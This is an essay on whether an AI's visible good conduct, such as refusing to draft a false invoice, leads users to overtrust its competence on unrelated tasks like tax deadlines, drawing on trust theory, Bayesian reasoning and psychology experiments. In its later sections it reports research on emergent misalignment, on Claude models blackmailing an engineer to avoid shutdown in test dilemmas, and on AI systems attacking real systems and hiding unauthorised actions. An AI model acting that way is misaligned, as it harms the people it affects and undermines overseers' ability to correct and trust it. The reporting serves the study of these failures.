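# Does Seeing an AI Behave Well in a Few Cases Make People Trust It Too Much in Others?

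## The question and the terms it needs

People who use an AI system see a small part of what it does and judge the rest from that part. This often works well enough, but it fails when the part they have seen has little to do with the task they are about to give it. Several fields bear on whether an AI system's good conduct leads people into this mistake: organisational psychology, older research on how operators work with automatic machinery, and newer experiments with robots and chatbots.

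Suppose the owner of a small building firm sees her business partner ask an AI assistant to draft an invoice for work the firm never did. The assistant refuses, saying the invoice would be fraudulent. A week later, she asks the same assistant when the firm's tax return is due. It gives a date, and she writes it in her calendar without checking it.

The date may well be right. What matters is why she didn't check, and one possible account has five steps:

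1. **Seen conduct.** She sees the assistant do something good. Here she was in the room. She might instead have read about it in a company's announcement, in which case someone picked the example for display (a showcased case).
2. **Moral impression.** She concludes that the assistant is honest or principled. She could also have put the refusal down to a crude filter.
3. **Inferred competence.** From its honesty she moves to the belief that the assistant is careful and knows its subject. Psychologists call this spread from one trait to another the halo effect.
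4. **Carry-over.** The belief, which she formed over an invoice, now covers tax deadlines.
5. **Unchecked reliance.** She acts on the answer without a second source.

Any step in this chain can fail to lead to the next. She may think the assistant is honest but ignorant. She may trust it to draft documents but doubt it on tax, or trust it on tax and still check because the fine is large. She may also skip the check for reasons unrelated to the invoice, such as being busy or letting the machine's output replace her own checking, which researchers call automation bias. An experiment that demonstrates one step therefore doesn't establish the others.

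The refusal to write a false invoice is some evidence about the system's tax answers, because a system that its developer trained to be honest may also be more willing to admit that it doesn't know a date. But a system can refuse to write the invoice without knowing the tax calendar.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a user's expectation that a system will do what she hopes of it, held while something is at stake. If late returns carried no penalty, the owner could accept the assistant's date without trusting the assistant in this sense, because a mistake would not hurt her. The requirement that something be at stake comes from an older definition that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, wrote for people who work together. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, on the expectation that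 the party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor it. They distinguish this from predictability, since employees who can predict that a boss will punish whoever brings bad news are unwilling to make themselves vulnerable by bringing it to him.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, adapted the idea to machines. They distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour such as accepting advice, following an instruction or handing over a task. On their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator can trust an automatic controller but leave it off because engaging it takes too long. People can also follow advice they half doubt because they have ten minutes left. So the owner's calendar entry is direct evidence of reliance but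 only indirect evidence of trust.

An assistant's trustworthiness is how well it actually performs or behaves, regardless of what users believe. Calibrated trust matches the assistant's trustworthiness in the task at hand, and overtrust exceeds it. People can also trust a system too little, and Lee and See give examples of both errors. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

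The words "in the task at hand" matter because a person's trust in a system can be right on average and still too high for one task. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how closely a person's trust follows the separate functions of a machine. Someone whose trust has low functional specificity has a single level of trust for the whole system. If an assistant drafts excellent letters but gets one tax deadline in five wrong, it may deserve its owner's good opinion overall, but she would still overtrust it on the deadline.

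Some philosophers object to speaking of trust in machines. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), they accept that people can rely on a machine, in the sense of predicting it from its past performance, but deny that people can trust one, because trust presupposes motives and commitments that a machine lacks. Gabriel and colleagues keep the word, arguing that some users experience the relationship as one of trust and that people can also trust a machine by way of those who designed and tested it. This second kind of trust fits the invoice case fairly well, because someone at the developer wanted the assistant to refuse such requests, and the owner may reasonably credit the company with some scruples. Otherwise the objection changes little here, since she can expect too much of the assistant's answer about a tax date whether or not it has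 motives.

### Ability and character

Mayer and colleagues reduced earlier accounts of what makes a person trustworthy, one of which listed ten conditions, to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the set of skills that gives someone influence within a particular domain. Benevolence is how much someone seems to want to do good to the person trusting them, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person trusting them finds acceptable, so someone who consistently puts profit above everything else may still lack it.

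They treated ability as specific to a domain, so colleagues may trust a gifted technician with an analysis but not with an important customer. They also said that the three factors are related but can vary separately, and gave the example of a potential mentor whose integrity is beyond doubt but who "may or may not have the knowledge and capabilities" to be of use. The owner of the building firm is in a similar position to that mentor's protégé, because the refusal is evidence about the AI's integrity, while getting the tax date right depends on its ability.

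One of their propositions may help explain why an early moral impression could strongly influence trust. They suggested that integrity should matter most at the start of a relationship, before a person has learned whether the other party wishes her in particular well. They were writing about colleagues in an organisation, and offered this as a hypothesis for others to test.

Robot researchers reached a similar division by having people sort words. Malle and Ullman (2023) describe how they built a trust questionnaire from the results in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*. They expected two kinds of trust and asked people to place 62 words and phrases, such as "skilled" and "honest", on a scale between them, but the ratings fell into four groups. In a later study, 92 people sorted 41 terms into two to six groups of their own making, and a fifth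 group emerged. The current questionnaire has four items for each of the five groups. Two of them, competent and reliable, make up the performance side of trust, and the other three, ethical, transparent and benevolent, make up the moral side.

The plainest terms for two kinds of trust are competence trust, the expectation that a system can do a task correctly, and moral trust, the expectation that it is honest and fair and will avoid harm. Gabriel and colleagues make nearly the same distinction for AI assistants. They separate competence trust, which concerns skills, from alignment trust, which concerns the motives and commitments of the assistant or its developer towards the user.

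Researchers don't all draw the line between them in the same place. Mayer and colleagues count unreliability against a person's integrity, while Malle and Ullman treat reliability as part of performance. *Mortal vs. Machine*, a scale for comparing trust in robots with trust in human co-workers, keeps ability and shared priorities but leaves out benevolence, on the grounds that current robots cannot have genuine goodwill.

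A more serious difficulty is that people separate the two sides better when they sort words than when they judge a particular machine. Malle and Ullman report that correlations between the subscales are often above .50. In an earlier experiment, *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (Ullman and Malle, 2019), 798 people recruited online each read a short description of a robot at work, such as one that selects airport passengers for pat-down searches. They rated the robot, read that its behaviour had since changed on one dimension, and rated it again. In one version the robot began to disregard the airport's procedures (less ethical); in another its success rate fell from 7 times out of 10 to 4 (less reliable). Ratings on each dimension also changed in response to evidence about other dimensions, but the changes fell into two groups, reliable with capable and ethical with sincere.

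The design can't establish that the overlap comes from people inferring competence from morals. A security robot that disregards procedures is plausibly worse at security, so a lower competence rating may be a sound inference. The descriptions that Ullman and Malle wrote to change impressions of capability and sincerity had little effect on any of the ratings. Participants also judged the same robot at the same job both times, so there was no new task for a belief to carry over to. People were more discriminating in Ullman's later dissertation, where news of an agent's kindness changed ratings of its benevolence more than its other ratings.

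### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The question here is only whether the trust people gain in an AI after seeing it behave well extends to tasks where that trust is not warranted. Two similar claims are that people trust AI too much and that they trust an AI more after it behaves well. It is easy to mistake evidence for one of these three claims for evidence for another.

In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue that users readily over-trust chatbots because the chatbots are fluent, sociable and seemingly competent. They list the halo effect among the causes, but their examples of traits that trigger it are fluency, politeness and an attractive interface, not moral conduct. They argue briefly from existing literature, without new data, and call for research to measure the gap between perceived and actual trustworthiness. If they are right, the owner might have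 accepted a tax date from any well-spoken chatbot, regardless of what happened with the invoice.

Gabriel and colleagues cite reviews in which prosocial behaviour by AI systems tended to inspire trust, although they caution that much of the research on trust in AI took place in controlled settings. Trust can rise in this way without becoming excessive. If the owner now expects the assistant to refuse the next fraudulent request too, she is probably right.

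Some invented numbers help. Suppose the assistant gives the correct tax deadline 80 times in 100, and consider three owners who all saw the refusal:

- One expected 90 correct answers beforehand and expects 90 now. She overtrusts the assistant, and the refusal did nothing.
- Another went from 60 to 75. An event that says little about tax has moved her, yet she doesn't overtrust. She is closer to the truth than she was, by luck.
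- The last went from 80 to 95. Hers is overgeneralized trust: overtrust in one task caused by evidence from another that says little about it.

In a survey that asked only how much they trust the assistant today, the first and last of these women would give similar answers, even though the refusal misled only one of them.

Low functional specificity, in Lee and See's sense, is close to overgeneralized trust but broader. It also covers an owner who saw the assistant build a flawless spreadsheet and then believed it about tax law. In the invoice case, the owner generalizes from evidence of moral behavior to a subject where she is badly placed to notice an error. Gabriel and colleagues single out such tasks, using managing one's finances as their example, because users without expertise may be unable to challenge an assistant's recommendations.

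### Why it matters now

AI developers have begun to write down what character their models should have. Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI a Model Spec, and MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, credit these two documents with bringing attention to the subject. In March 2026 they published a more specific proposal, *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, through Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works. They want AI systems to have "proactive prosocial drives" that lead them to benefit people other than the user, through useful actions as well as refusals, even if this makes the systems slightly less helpful. They give two human examples. A city planner raises the risk of flooding without being asked and proposes better drainage, and a financial adviser mentions to a client the option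 of leaving money to charity and explains the tax implications.

Current documents give this limited support. Davidson and MacAskill read Claude's constitution as permitting some of it, and the Model Spec as forbidding the assistant to adopt societal benefit as an independent goal. In their experience, though, the models have more such drives than the documents imply. Forethought's *AI for decision advice* similarly argues that an AI adviser should sometimes point out an ethical consideration the person has missed, without applying pressure. Its author found that leading models did this less than they should.

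Davidson and MacAskill answer three objections to their proposal: companies might use prosocial drives to impose their own values, the drives might make an AI more likely to seize power, and they might make it harder to interpret evidence that an AI is working against its overseers. Their remedies include choosing uncontroversial drives, making them public, preferring narrow habits to broad goals, and ranking the drives below prohibitions on deception and sabotage. None of the objections concerns how accurate users will think the system is.

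Yet the proposal would change what users see. Ordinary users probably see few refusals, because they seldom ask for anything an assistant ought to refuse. A system that volunteered warnings would show them good conduct during everyday work. That conduct would also be harder to interpret. An AI adviser that brings up a charitable bequest and gets the tax implications right has shown both concern for others and some knowledge of tax law. A client who then trusted it more on tax might be partly justified, and a researcher would have trouble working out whether the adviser's concern or its knowledge had increased her trust.

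## How much one good act should raise a user's trust

The owner of the building firm learned something about the assistant when she saw it refuse to write a false invoice, so some rise in her trust may be reasonable. Saying that her trust in its tax answers rose too far requires an estimate of how strong the refusal was as evidence. Bayes' rule, the probability formula for revising a belief given new evidence, provides one.

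The rule is simplest with odds. A belief of 50% corresponds to odds of 1 to 1, and a belief of 80% to odds of 4 to 1. In this form it says:

> odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the belief is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the belief is false. When the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1, and even admirable conduct should not change the belief.

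### The refusal as evidence about tax

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every AI system is either reliable or unreliable on tax, and that the owner initially thinks the two equally likely. Suppose also that 95% of reliable systems would refuse to help with a fraud, and so would 90% of unreliable ones, because nearly all developers train their assistants to refuse such requests. The likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so a refusal should move her odds that the system is reliable from 1:1 to 1.06:1, which raises her belief from 50% to about 51%. Counting gives the same answer, since 185 out of 100 reliable and 100 unreliable systems would refuse, and 95 of those are reliable.

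A user who thinks a reliable system is twice as likely to refuse as an unreliable one will instead reach odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, that the system is reliable. She would be right only if about 48% of the unreliable systems refused. She is treating one refusal as if it were about thirteen independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as a single refusal really is. Thirteen refusals of the same invoice would not justify her confidence, because a system that refuses it once will nearly always refuse it again, so the repeats add little evidence.

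These beliefs imply different expectations about tax deadlines. Suppose reliable systems get 95 in 100 right and unreliable ones get 65. The owner should then expect 80 correct answers before the refusal and a little over 80 after it. The user who doubles her odds that the system is reliable expects 85. Someone whose expectation rose from 80 to 95 would be treating the refusal as proof that the system is reliable.

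Compliance would have been much stronger evidence. Under the same assumptions, 5% of reliable systems and 10% of unreliable ones would write the false invoice, so her belief that the assistant is reliable should fall from 50% to 33%. Good conduct can raise trust only slightly when almost every system shows it, while a lapse can lower trust a good deal. Before she tests the assistant, she can't expect the test to make her more confident on average, because the likely small gain and the unlikely large loss cancel out exactly.

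An admission of error is harder to interpret, because the system must first have made the error. With the error rates above, 5 in 100 for a reliable system and 35 in 100 for an unreliable one, an error on a tax question is seven times as likely from the unreliable system. Learning of one should therefore lower the owner's belief that her assistant is reliable from 50% to 12.5%. If the reliable system admits 80% of its errors and the unreliable one 40%, the admission is twice as likely from the reliable system, which should raise her belief to 22%. She should think better of an assistant that admits an error than of one that hides it, but she shouldn't trust its tax answers more than she did before the error.

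Bayes' rule sets a standard for how much a belief should change, but a user who follows it perfectly may still trust an unreliable assistant too much. Users can also change their trust too little when the evidence is good, so a small change isn't in itself a sign of sound judgment.

The calculation also uses only the fact that the assistant refused. If the refusal had included a correct account of which records a tax inspector would compare with the invoice, the likelihood ratio could have been well above 1.06.

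### Examples that someone picked

The owner in this example saw the refusal herself. Someone reading a company's announcement has weaker evidence, even if she only wants to know how the system behaves and doesn't care about tax.

Suppose a user thinks a system is equally likely to be one that behaves well 90% of the time or one that does so 30% of the time. If a randomly chosen act turns out to be good, the user's belief that the system is the better one should rise from 50% to 75%, because a good act is three times as likely from the better system. Now suppose the company ran 20 attempts and published a good one. Both systems would almost certainly produce at least one good act in 20, since even the worse one would fail every time with a probability of only 0.7^20, or about 0.0008. The published act therefore favours the better system by only about 1.001 to 1, which leaves the user's belief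 at almost exactly 50%.

| Attempts from which the company picks one good act | Chance that the 90% system supplies one | Chance that the 30% system supplies one | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 3.00 | 75% |
| 2 | 99% | 51% | 1.94 | 66% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 83.2% | 1.20 | 55% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97.2% | 1.03 | 51% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.001 | 50% |

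The example loses most of its value as evidence by the fifth attempt to produce it. Readers rarely know how many attempts it took, and a company with a working model can easily make another.

The company could supply strong evidence by publishing all the attempts, including the failures. If the attempts were independent, 18 good acts out of 20 would favour the better system by nearly 8 million to 1. The problem with the showcased case is therefore that readers don't know how many attempts there were, more than that the company wants to look good.

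The same is true of scandals. A random attempt is seven times as likely to be bad if it comes from the worse system, but a journalist who searches through 100 attempts by either system will almost certainly find a bad one. Anecdotes from friends are probably weaker evidence than a random attempt but stronger than the journalist's example, since people retell the striking ones.

The table assumes that the company would always publish a good act if it had one. If a company rarely publishes anything, readers may learn a little about its priorities from its choice to publish, for instance that it cares about fraud. They still don't learn how often the system meets those priorities.

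### Whether capable models behave better

The 95% and 90% figures in the tax example were guesses. The true ratio depends on how closely good conduct and skill go together in the systems people use, and there is some reason to think they do.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 configurations of language models with human judgments from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people made 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. Most models were given 10,000 such dilemmas, which varied nine factors such as the victims' age, their number and whether they were crossing legally. The study measured how strongly each factor affected each model's choices and how far the resulting pattern was from the human one. Larger models tended to be closer to the human pattern, with a rank correlation of −0.73 between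 size and distance. A model ten times as large was on average about 21% closer. Models that reason at length before they answer were also closer, particularly among the small ones.

Larger models also generally know more, so someone who learns only that a model's moral judgments resemble people's has some reason to think the model is large and therefore knowledgeable. But this is a weak basis for trusting its answer to a tax question. Takemoto measured what models say about imaginary car crashes, and a model may judge those crashes as people do and still write a false invoice. Agreement with the average respondent is also a debatable measure of good morals.

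The correlation is also hard to apply to the owner's case because Takemoto's models ranged from 0.27 billion to roughly 1,000 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while someone who uses a commercial assistant is mostly choosing among models near the top of that range. Takemoto found that scores there were closer together, and a correlation that is strong across the whole range can still be of little use for telling one large model from another. There are exceptions among small models too. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), an earlier comparison, found that version 3 of an 8-billion-parameter model was at a distance of 0.8 from human judgments, while version 3.1, which was the same size, was at 1.6.

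Myers and Everett studied whether people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* They accept that capable models now tend to match human moral intuitions better, and attribute this largely to developers' deliberate safety work. A capable model without such training, or one that someone has fine-tuned to remove it, doesn't show the same alignment. People who link intelligence with morality may then be roughly right at present "but for the wrong reasons", and would go wrong if competition led companies to spend less on safety. Inferring skill from good conduct calls for the same caution. If the companies that train their models to behave well are also the ones that can afford to make them accurate, a refusal is some evidence of accuracy, but that depends on the state of the industry and could change within a year or two.

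### How far bad conduct spreads

Researchers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, and then check whether its behavior changes in other situations. This lets them study what happens within a single model, which comparisons between models don't show.

Betley and colleagues produced the best-known result of this kind by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure computer code, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) summarises. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves or arguing for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and others have since produced it by training models on bad advice in many fields. If bad conduct in one area can lead to bad conduct in others, a user whose assistant helped with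 a fraud would have some reason to doubt its honesty on other subjects.

A model can become more honest and still often give misaligned answers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the model's score on MASK, a test of whether a model's statements match what it believes, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then shifted the model's internal activity towards honesty while it ran. In two versions of this treatment, the MASK score rose to 79.4% and 74.6%, but 24.2% and 20.8% of answers were still misaligned. Even a high MASK score would not show how good a model's tax answers are, because a model can sincerely report a wrong date.

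Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Domingues and colleagues say earlier work found it across model families and sizes, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) systematically tested 12 open models and found it consistently in only 2, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The models learned the narrow task before they began to misbehave more widely, and stopping training early usually prevented both the misbehaviour and a loss of truthfulness. Models stopped early kept over 90% of their performance on the task. Larger models were also more susceptible, which counts somewhat against the idea that larger models have better morals.

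Some of the disagreement may come from measurement. Domingues and colleagues note that most researchers have another model grade the answers, and that the reported rates depend on the grader, the cut-off scores and a small set of questions. A fine-tuned model may also give bad answers because the training has made it less capable. They therefore built a benchmark that measures capability separately and scores eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and hallucination (confidently inventing facts). Across eight open models and 13 sets of training data, they found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could differ greatly in the kinds they showed. Hallucination is the kind closest to giving a wrong tax date, and a user who catches a model in another kind of misbehaviour can't safely conclude that it also invents facts.

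### How far good conduct spreads

All those models were trained on bad behaviour, and good behaviour may not spread in the same way. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested this more directly in *Teaching Claude Why*, working with earlier Claude models that sometimes did harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted temptations very similar to those in the test. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%, but it fell to about 3% when the examples also included the assistant's reasoning about its values. However, training directly on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations. A much smaller set of examples, in which the assistant advised a *user* who faced an ethical dilemma, improved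 the test score just as much and carried over better to one of those audits. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about AIs that behave well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Two models can behave identically in the case a user sees and differently elsewhere. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after training on similar invented dilemmas, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Someone who had only watched both models decline to blackmail an engineer could not have told them apart. The owner has the same problem with the invoice, because a model trained specifically on invoice fraud and one with broader principles would both refuse. Behavior can even depend on a name. In a test involving the sabotage of cancer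 research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story was not called Claude.

OpenAI got less encouraging results with a related method in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* Before the stage that teaches a model to reason, its researchers trained the model on documents that depicted AI systems as aligned or misaligned. The misaligned documents made the model behave worse in settings similar to the documents, but those effects tended to disappear after the reasoning stage. The choice of documents made no substantial difference on more realistic chat and agent tests. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that their improvements survived later training. Neither result settles the question, because the two companies used different models and documents, and OpenAI presents its findings as early negative results.

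Lindsey (2026), who leads a team at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that were not allowed. He is describing his priorities and presents no new experiment to show that training generalizes poorly, but he has little reason to exaggerate the failures of his own company's training.

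Conduct can also change while skill stays much the same. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise short training runs, each aimed at one of ten faults, such as deception, flattery or giving in to users who try to talk a model out of its safeguards. The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults and largely preserved general capability. The improvements also held up on a separate benchmark and in longer conversations, which is evidence that good conduct can carry over to other settings when the training is well chosen. These results show that a developer can make a model noticeably more honest without making it noticeably better informed, but they can't show how often conduct and skill change together in ordinary development, because the agents were told to preserve capability.

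### Skill in one task and skill in the next

Even an owner who had seen the assistant do something skilful would need to be careful about assuming it was as good at tax. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents finished research tasks without human help. From August 1 to October 18, the estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A researcher who had watched the agents monitor training runs and expected the same success rate for writing serving code would have overestimated it by 54 percentage points.

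Despite that gap, skill at monitoring is still useful evidence. Serving code may be harder, and an agent that is better than its rivals at one task may well be better at both. But a success rate from one task can't be assumed to hold for another, even when both are technical work for the same company. Refusing to take part in a fraud and knowing a tax deadline have less in common than those two tasks, so the first is weaker evidence of the second.

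To estimate the likelihood ratio of the refusal directly, someone would have to give many assistants both fraudulent requests and tax questions, then count how often the accurate and the inaccurate ones refuse the fraudulent requests. None of these researchers made that comparison. The ratio might be higher than 1.06 if careful developers attend to both honesty and accuracy, or below 1 if the weaker systems rely on crude filters that block any mention of fraud. But if at least 90% of the assistants that are unreliable on tax would refuse to write the invoice, the ratio can't exceed 100/90, and an owner who started at 50% should not go above 53%, however closely conduct and skill are linked.

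## How people judge other people's competence from their morals

Likelihood ratios imply that the owner of the building firm should become only slightly more confident in the assistant's tax answers after the refusal, but few people do that calculation. Psychologists have studied for about a century how people infer one of a person's qualities from another, and nearly all of this work is about people judging other people.

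### The halo effect

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike observed that people who rate someone on several qualities tend to think of that person as generally good or generally inferior, and that this feeling affects each rating. A manager who likes an employee's honesty may also rate him as clever. The usual evidence for this halo effect was that ratings of different qualities rose and fell together, but that alone doesn't show that one judgment influenced another. *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) points out that people with pleasant personalities may really be better looking on average. To show that one judgment influences another, an experimenter has to change one quality and hold the other fixed.

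The experiment involved 118 students at the University of Michigan and a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a marked accent. Half the students watched a seven-minute interview in which he was warm, respectful of his students and keen on discussion. The other half watched him answer the same questions coldly, saying, for instance, that he set weekly quizzes because students could not be trusted to do the reading. Most students who saw the warm interview found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold one found it irritating. About half of the first group disliked his accent, compared with the overwhelming majority of the second. When 34 other students watched the interviews without sound, they rated his looks and mannerisms nearly the same in both, so what he said must have made the difference.

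The students didn't notice this. Most of those the researchers asked denied that their liking for the instructor had affected their other ratings. Those who had seen the cold version tended to believe the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

Nisbett and Wilson distinguished a weak halo effect, in which people use their general impression of someone to fill in what they don't know, from a strong one, in which the impression changes their judgment of something they can see, such as the instructor's face. The owner of the building firm has no evidence about the assistant's tax answers, so a weak halo effect would be enough to mislead her. But the instructor was cold rather than immoral, and nobody rated how well he knew psychology.

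### Wrongdoers seem less competent

Stellar and Willer (2018), in *Unethical and Inept?*, tested the link between morals and competence directly in six studies with 1,567 participants. In a pilot study, they first asked 98 people whether you can tell anything about a man's skill at work from his private misconduct. The examples were a waiter who shoplifted, an engineer who neglected his elderly parent and a doctor who cheated on his spouse. In all three cases, 82% answered that you can't.

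When other participants judged particular people, what they knew about a person's morals affected how competent they thought he was. In one study, students rated from 0 to 10 how well a teacher, a researcher and an investment banker would do their jobs in future. Twenty minutes later they rated the same men again, this time after learning something about their private lives. Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points when the man had shoplifted, neglected a parent or been unfaithful.

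In a laboratory study, 150 students read a file about a man who had supposedly taken part in an earlier experiment. Students whose file mentioned that he had cheated to win a prize rated his competence as a student and employee at 4.13 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.14 among those who read nothing about his conduct. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each student liked him, which is some evidence that the ratings reflected more than a general good or bad feeling about him.

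The striking contrast with the pilot study may exaggerate how little people know about their own judgments. The pilot allowed only yes-or-no answers, so someone who thinks adultery is almost irrelevant to a doctor's competence would probably have answered no, but might still take half a point off the doctor's rating. The later ratings also came from different people.

Stellar and Willer proposed a more specific explanation than a halo effect. They suggested that people see immoral acts as a sign of low social intelligence (skill at understanding others and handling social situations), and see this skill as a large part of competence. If so, misconduct should damage a person's reputation most for social tasks. The students in the laboratory study did mark the cheat down more for working in a team or leading a group than for tasks such as driving a car. In another study, 190 people rated a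 man on 41 good traits after reading about something moral or immoral he had done, and what they read had a stronger effect on their ratings of the more social traits.

The prediction failed in another experiment, where participants watched a video of an economic game in which one man either shared $40 with the player who had trusted him or kept all of it. They then guessed how well he had done at building a tower. His selfishness lowered their estimates just as much when he supposedly built the tower alone as when he built it with three other people.

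In their last study, Stellar and Willer varied whether participants were told that a man had high social intelligence. The 205 participants saw his average ratings from ten co-workers, who had scored his morality at either 7.87 or 2.13 out of 10. With no further information, participants rated the moral man's competence at 6.44 and the immoral man's at 5.56. When the profile also gave him a high score for social intelligence, the ratings were 6.58 and 6.28, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. However, their explanation depends on the gap shrinking, and the reduction was not itself significant (p = 0.25), so the study is consistent with the explanation but does not establish it.

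In *Disgraced Professionals*, Lee, Priniski and colleagues (2021) doubted both the size of the penalty and the reason for it. Stellar and Willer had told participants very little about the men's abilities, so participants had little to weigh against their moral impressions. Lee and colleagues gave 202 people detailed biographies of successful professionals, including their degrees, prizes and main achievements. Each participant read one biography that ended with a hobby and another that ended with either a murder in a quarrel over drugs or a series of sexual assaults. Agreement that the man was talented and brilliant in his field fell only from 5.70 after the hobby to 5.43 after the crime, on a seven-point scale.

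When Lee and colleagues measured both possible explanations together, distance accounted for the drop and social intelligence no longer did. Participants found the wrongdoer harder to relate to and less interesting, and those who felt this most rated his ability lower. The disagreement matters for the tax question because knowing a filing deadline takes no social skill. If Stellar and Willer are right, a moral impression should affect trust in tax answers less than trust in, say, advice about a difficult colleague. If the cause is a general halo or a feeling of closeness, there is no reason to expect a smaller effect on tax answers.

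None of these experiments shows that participants made a mistake. Stellar and Willer say that people who behave immorally may actually be less competent, and that they did not test this. To show a mistake, researchers need a task in which they control how good everyone is at it.

### Consulting the wrong expert

Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) built such a task in *Epistemic spillovers*, using political agreement instead of moral conduct. They recruited 154 Americans online and had each complete 160 short trials, half about shapes and half about politics.

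On a shape trial, the participant saw a coloured shape and guessed whether it was a "blap", a category the researchers had made up. She then saw the answer of another person, or "source", and learned which of them had been right. On a political trial she said whether she agreed with a statement, such as that a lower voting age would get young people interested in politics, and then saw whether the same source agreed. There were four sources, each with a picture of an animal for a face. Participants believed they were people who had done the task earlier, but they were simple programs:

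- Two agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements. One of these was right about 80% of the shapes and the other about 50%.
- Two agreed with her on only 20% of the statements. Again, one was right about 80% of the shapes and the other about 50%.

The researchers had decided at random which shapes were blaps, so participants could only guess on their own. A source that was right half the time on these yes-or-no questions was no better than guessing, so only the two accurate sources could help them.

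Participants had enough evidence to identify the accurate sources. Each source answered 20 shape questions, so an accurate source would get about 16 right and one at chance about 10. For someone who knew that every source was one kind or the other, 16 right answers would favour the accurate kind by about 47 to 1. The participants did not know there were only two kinds, and they had to keep track of four animals at once while half the trials were about something else.

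After this learning stage, participants took a 12-question test. For each question, they saw two of the sources and picked the one more similar to themselves. The 57 of 154 participants who got fewer than 11 right left the experiment. The other 97 rated each source's competence at shapes from 0 to 100, then began the choice stage. For each of 120 new shapes, they made a guess, chose which of two sources to consult, saw that source's answer and could then change their own. They received no more feedback. They expected a bonus that depended on performance, so they had a financial reason to consult whoever was best at shapes.

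Marks and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 101 new participants. Each cell in the table shows the original result first and the repeat result second. In the choices column, 25% would mean no preference.

| Source | Competence rating | Share of choices | How often participants switched when the source disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, 80% accurate | 75 / 72 | 33% / 33% | 62% / 58% |
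| Like-minded, 50% accurate | 69 / 67 | 30% / 27% | 57% / 45% |
| Dissenting, 80% accurate | 63 / 62 | 24% / 23% | 58% / 52% |
| Dissenting, 50% accurate | 56 / 58 | 13% / 18% | 42% / 41% |

Participants rated a source that shared their politics but was only guessing higher than one that disagreed with them but was usually right, by 69 to 63. They did take accuracy into account, and rated the more accurate source higher whether or not it shared their politics. But being right 80% of the time instead of 50% raised a source's rating by about 6 points, while political agreement raised it by about 12. Giving politics any weight was clearly a mistake, because the researchers had made a source's politics unrelated to its skill at shapes.

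The evidence about behaviour is more mixed. In the original experiment, participants consulted the like-minded guesser more often than the accurate dissenter (30% against 24%). In the repeat, the difference was smaller (27% against 23%) and could be due to chance, although participants still showed a general preference for like-minded sources. Participants did not give the guesser's answers more weight once they had seen them. They changed their own answers about equally often in response to both sources in the original experiment, and somewhat more often in response to the accurate dissenter in the repeat. This comparison probably makes participants look more discerning than they were, because it includes only people who had chosen to consult every source at least once.

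Marks and colleagues also estimated how much of the preference for like-minded sources came from the false belief that those sources were better at the shape task. They used a mediation analysis, which measures how much the link between two things weakens after adjusting for a third. In the original experiment, adjusting for the competence ratings weakened the link between political agreement and choice of source by about 40%. Participants may have had other reasons for the rest of the preference, such as enjoying the company of people who agree with them. The ratings accounted for nearly all of the influence of political agreement on whether participants switched their answers. The mediation analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because the researchers controlled the sources' politics and accuracy but only observed the ratings.

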